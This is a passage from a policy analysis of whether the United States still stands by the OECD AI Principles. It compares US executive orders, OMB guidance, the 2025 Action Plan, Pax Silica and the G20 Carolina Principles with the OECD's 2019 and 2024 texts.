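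OMB also requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". This requirement is closer to the OECD's provision on challenging harmful results than anything in the 2020 order, and unlike the 2022 Blueprint, it binds agencies. It does not cover private companies or require an explanation of the system's logic. OMB presents the safeguards as part of a series of domestic policies that includes the AI in Government Act and Trump's orders.

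### The same officials on both sides

Supporters of the Principles have a good explanation for the missing citations. American officials helped write the OECD's text, so they didn't need to cite it when they put the same ideas into their own. The clearest example is Kratsios, who led the US delegation in Paris and whose office, OSTP, helped draft M-21-06, according to FedScoop's *‘Avoid a precautionary approach’ when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies* (2020). When OMB published the memorandum, Kratsios said the United States was "taking the lead to set the regulatory rules of the road" for AI.

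Shared authorship would explain the word "stewardship" and the overlap on disclosure. It also means US policy may have influenced the Principles rather than the reverse. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, recall in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’* (2026) that the first Trump administration worked with allies at the OECD to establish the Principles. Rotenberg helped draft them.

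This reply weakens the argument from silence but gives little support to the view that the Principles shaped US policy. If American officials took their own ideas to Paris and then used them again at home, the endorsement changed little. A better test is whether the US texts of 2020 include the parts of the Recommendation that the administration was least likely to have proposed, such as labour rights, reducing inequality and the right to challenge a result. If the endorsement had changed US policy, some of these should have appeared. Executive Order 13960 contains none of them. M-21-06 comes closest with its instruction that agencies weigh the "distributional effects" of regulation, but Clinton's 1993 order already included a similar instruction.

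### Endorsed but not carried out

CAIDP has argued for years that the United States endorsed the Principles without properly implementing them. Its annual index of national AI policies scores endorsement and implementation separately. Rotenberg (2026) presented the 2026 edition, which covers 90 countries, in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* and reported that the United States had fallen to the third of five tiers. He said the Trump administration had "effectively abandoned its commitments", including the Principles that Trump's first administration signed.

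The downgrade is only indirect evidence about the Principles. Most of the index's twelve measures concern other matters, and Rotenberg attributed the fall to events since January 2025. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggested that state laws may have kept the country in the middle of the rankings. If so, the country would rank lower on federal policy alone.

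CAIDP's older complaints are more useful here because it made them under Biden, who was friendlier to its aims. In October 2022, CAIDP (2022) urged a federal advisory committee to propose that the White House commit to a plan for implementing the Principles, and complained that the country had no unified national AI policy and no legal framework for AI safeguards. Five months later, CAIDP (2023) repeated the request and pointed out that OMB had still not produced its guidance on agencies' use of AI, though even the roadmap for it had been due by June 2021. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024.

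CAIDP has not always criticised Trump. Hickok and Rotenberg write that earlier editions of the index reported favourably on his first administration's work at the OECD and on Executive Order 13960, which they call "imperfect" but credit with taking public trust and accountability seriously.

The OECD's 2024 review was more favorable, concluding that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation. In a passage on countries that draw on its work, the OECD (2024) gave the NIST framework as the American example. The OECD and CAIDP disagree largely about whether voluntary guidance counts as implementation. The OECD accepts it, whereas CAIDP wants laws that people can rely on. By CAIDP's standard, the United States had not implemented the Principles by June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Congress had enacted no law giving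 the government broad authority to regulate AI.

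## Whether the United States still stands by the Principles

The United States still formally adheres to the Principles. The OECD's 2026 copy of the Recommendation lists it among the organisation's 38 members, all of which the OECD counts as Adherents. Rotenberg's charge that the second Trump administration has "effectively abandoned" the Principles is therefore about conduct. His charge has some basis, because senior officials now attack global governance of AI and some of the values in the text. But they still promote most of the OECD's advice to governments, and their views on regulation are close to what Kratsios said in Paris in 2019.

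### What officials have said since 2025

In July 2025 the White House published its national strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, keeps a copy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration lists the OECD with the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and others as bodies that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies. It complains that "too many of these efforts" have called for burdensome regulation, promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", or come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance.

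The administration did not say which body each complaint was about. The complaint about Chinese companies fits the OECD poorly, since China is not a member. The complaint about cultural agendas could easily refer to the Recommendation, which covers diversity, social justice and gender inequality.

Despite its complaints, the plan tells the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in international bodies, which requires the United States to stay in them, to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation and reflect American values. The same passage supports "like-minded nations working together", which is close to Kratsios's 2019 phrase "like-minded democracies".

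Kratsios, now the director of OSTP, has been blunter abroad, rejecting global governance of AI at the United Nations in September 2025 and again in India five months later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also complained that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for centralised control, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He gave the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an example of a forum with the wrong attitude, but did not mention the OECD.

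Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, was more guarded in June 2026. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, he called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to do so.

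Later that month Helberg unveiled the Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment", joint research and investment in energy, chips and data centres. They name their shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". Of these, only the rule of law is among the values in the OECD's second principle. The declaration does not mention human rights, transparency or the OECD.

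MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that nearly three dozen countries had signed the declaration, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* put the number at 35 economies. On the day of the launch, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the summit that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He named the United Nations and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which is a Chinese initiative.

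The administration then took its message to the G20. In September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed to *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States had proposed. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should apply their existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They should also consider what societies lose when they delay or forgo a technology. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, Kratsios urged governments not to treat each technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

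The Carolina Principles are less strict than some press coverage suggested. The adopted text contains no instruction to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) described the accord as a call to do so. The text does not name the OECD or AI, and refers throughout to "emerging technologies".

### How much of this is new

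Kratsios had already made nearly all of the argument about regulation in Paris. If light regulation was compatible with the Principles in 2019, it is hard to see why it would breach them now.

The Carolina Principles also resemble the OECD's recommendations to governments. Both cover research funding, shared data and infrastructure, controlled testing, technical standards and training. Under both, governments should "review and adapt" their regulation. The OECD now recommends "outcome-based approaches", and the G20 ministers endorsed "outcome-oriented standards". These phrases are too common in policy writing to prove that the wording was borrowed, but they make it hard to argue that the United States now rejects the OECD's whole text.

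Parts of the Action Plan also fit the five principles for AI actors. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It also calls for more testing of AI systems, plans for responding when they fail, and rapid retraining of workers who lose their jobs to AI. OMB's 2025 safeguards for high-impact AI in federal agencies and the OECD-derived definition in federal law also remain in place.

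The bigger change is in how officials speak about values. In Paris, Kratsios passed over parts of the Principles but presented them as a statement of "shared values", which included fairness, diversity and less inequality. In New Delhi he criticised ideas in the text, giving equity as an example of an ideological obsession.

The United States has also changed its choice of partners. American officials valued the OECD in 2019 because its members were democracies, but in 2026 they sought agreement on their approach from the G20, which includes China and Russia. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick celebrated "a historic moment of unity". The ministers' accompanying statement refers to "fundamental freedoms" but not to human rights or democracy. The presence of China and Russia does not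 fully explain this omission, because both countries also took part in 2019, when the G20 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

### Whether a non-binding text is "global governance"

Kratsios rejected "global governance" of AI in New Delhi. The term could cover the OECD Recommendation, but his explanation suggests a narrower meaning. He objected to putting AI under "bureaucracies and centralized control", and Helberg objected to putting it under "supranational" bodies. The Recommendation does not give the OECD that kind of control, because it is not binding.

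The administration's own diplomacy supports the narrow reading. It organised two international statements on AI policy in one summer, which it would not have done if it opposed all such statements. The Carolina Principles, like the OECD's, are a non-binding list of shared principles negotiated among governments. Bean notes that critics fault Pax Silica for being non-binding and too centred on the United States.

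Some US criticisms could still apply to the OECD's text even though it is voluntary. The Action Plan criticises vague "codes of conduct", which are usually voluntary too. In New Delhi, Kratsios told governments that they need not join international efforts "that are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The OECD's text does not sacrifice self-determination, because it is non-binding, but it becomes symbolic if a government does nothing to carry it out.

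On balance, the slogan is poor evidence that the United States has repudiated the Principles. Officials have aimed it at the United Nations and China, and under the one major strategy that names the OECD, American diplomats are to argue their case inside such bodies. The contents of the Recommendation are a more serious problem for the administration, especially since the OECD revised it.

### What the 2024 revision added

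The OECD revised the Recommendation twice after 2019. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024 it made broader changes, after a five-year review found the text still useful but in need of updating, partly because of generative AI.

The Biden administration was in office for both revisions. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council makes recommendations by agreement among all members, though a member may abstain. The United States could therefore have blocked the new text but did not. It also had a small influence on the drafting. The OECD's review (2024) proposed a simpler description of the stages in an AI system's life, noting that NIST was already using one in its risk management framework, and the revised Recommendation includes the simpler description.

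Several of the additions suit the Trump administration, or at least do not trouble it. Others conflict with its stated policy.

| Main additions in 2024 | US position since January 2025 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression | The Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework | Conflict |
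| Pursue "environmental sustainability" | The Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to climate change | Conflict in spirit |
| Co-operate across borders on "interoperable governance and policy environments" | Kratsios says governance must be local; the Carolina Principles support voluntary co-operation | Partial |
| Guard against misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose | A June 2026 order asks companies to let the government review models before release for security risks | Partial: voluntary, and limited to security |
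| Explain a system's capabilities and limitations | The Action Plan funds research on explaining AI outputs | Partial: research, with no general duty to disclose |
| Be able to override, repair or safely decommission harmful systems | OMB requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply | Close for agencies; no rule for companies |
| Manage risks through responsible business conduct, including risks to labour and intellectual property rights | The G20 statement supports intellectual property rights and training for workers | Partial |

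The sharpest conflict is over the NIST framework, from which the Action Plan orders NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Of the three, only misinformation was new to the OECD's text in 2024. The 2019 text already listed diversity among the values AI actors should respect and called for "advancing inclusion of underrepresented populations" and reducing gender inequality. Neither version mentions climate change, but both call for protecting natural environments.

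Going back to the 2019 wording would not solve the administration's problem, because Trump's first administration endorsed language on diversity and inclusion that his second wants removed from federal guidance. The conflict is sharper because that guidance is the NIST framework, which the OECD's 2024 review gave as its example of American work that draws on the Principles.

The administration could answer that the Recommendation does not prescribe the wording of technical guidance. It could add that it is defending freedom of expression, which the OECD also protects in its passages on misinformation. The Action Plan presents the changes to the framework as protecting free speech, and says the government should buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". The administration is also willing to act on some false content. The plan has a section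 on synthetic media in the legal system, and Helberg listed deepfakes among the harms that might justify international co-operation.

This answer is reasonable on misinformation, where the OECD itself asks for a balance, but much weaker on diversity and inclusion. Adherents agreed to "promote and implement" all five principles and to treat them as a whole, so a government that removes one subject from its main guidance on AI risk is at least being selective.

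### The American seat at the OECD

Trump has ordered officials to withdraw from several global bodies, as Nextgov noted, but the United States remains on the OECD's 2026 list of members. The OECD counts 47 adherents to the Principles on its overview page, one more than in December 2023.

The United States and the OECD have stayed in contact. The OECD was a guest when the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, which NE Global covered in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The invitation to this meeting on supply chains shows that Washington is still willing to deal with the organisation, but it is little evidence of American work on the Principles themselves.

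The OECD (2026) introduced its OECD.AI Index in February to compare countries' AI capabilities and track their progress in carrying out the Recommendation. A high score for the United States would not necessarily show commitment to the Principles, because a country with leading companies, large data centres and generous research funding could do well on capabilities while its government ignored the passages on fairness and contesting harmful results.

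### What would settle the question

A formal notice that the United States no longer adheres to the Recommendation would settle the question. The administration has little reason to send one, because the Recommendation imposes no penalties and remaining an adherent gives American officials a say over its future wording. Continued adherence is therefore only modest evidence of support for the Principles.

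A reaffirmation that named the OECD Principles would be more informative. The nearest equivalent in the main American-led texts of 2025 and 2026 is one sentence in the G20 ministers' statement from Chapel Hill: "We acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles" (G20, 2026). The United States hosted the meeting and accepted the sentence. But "acknowledge" is weaker than "reaffirm", and any other member could have asked for the sentence. The G20 also took its principles from the OECD's 2019 wording, so the sentence does not show that the United States accepts the 2024 additions. The same statement includes a call to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The administration could repeat, strengthen or drop the acknowledgement at the G20 leaders' summit, due in Florida in December 2026.

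The best test would be a vote on a new revision, because the United States would have to take a position on specific wording. It could ask the OECD to remove the passages on misinformation and diversity, as it did with the NIST framework. If other members refused, it could block the revision, leaving the 2024 text in force, or abstain, and the new version would not apply to it. The next review of the Recommendation is not due until May 2029, four months after Trump's term ends. The OECD can revise the text sooner, as it did when it updated its definition of an AI system in 2023, but members that want to keep the present wording have good reason to wait.
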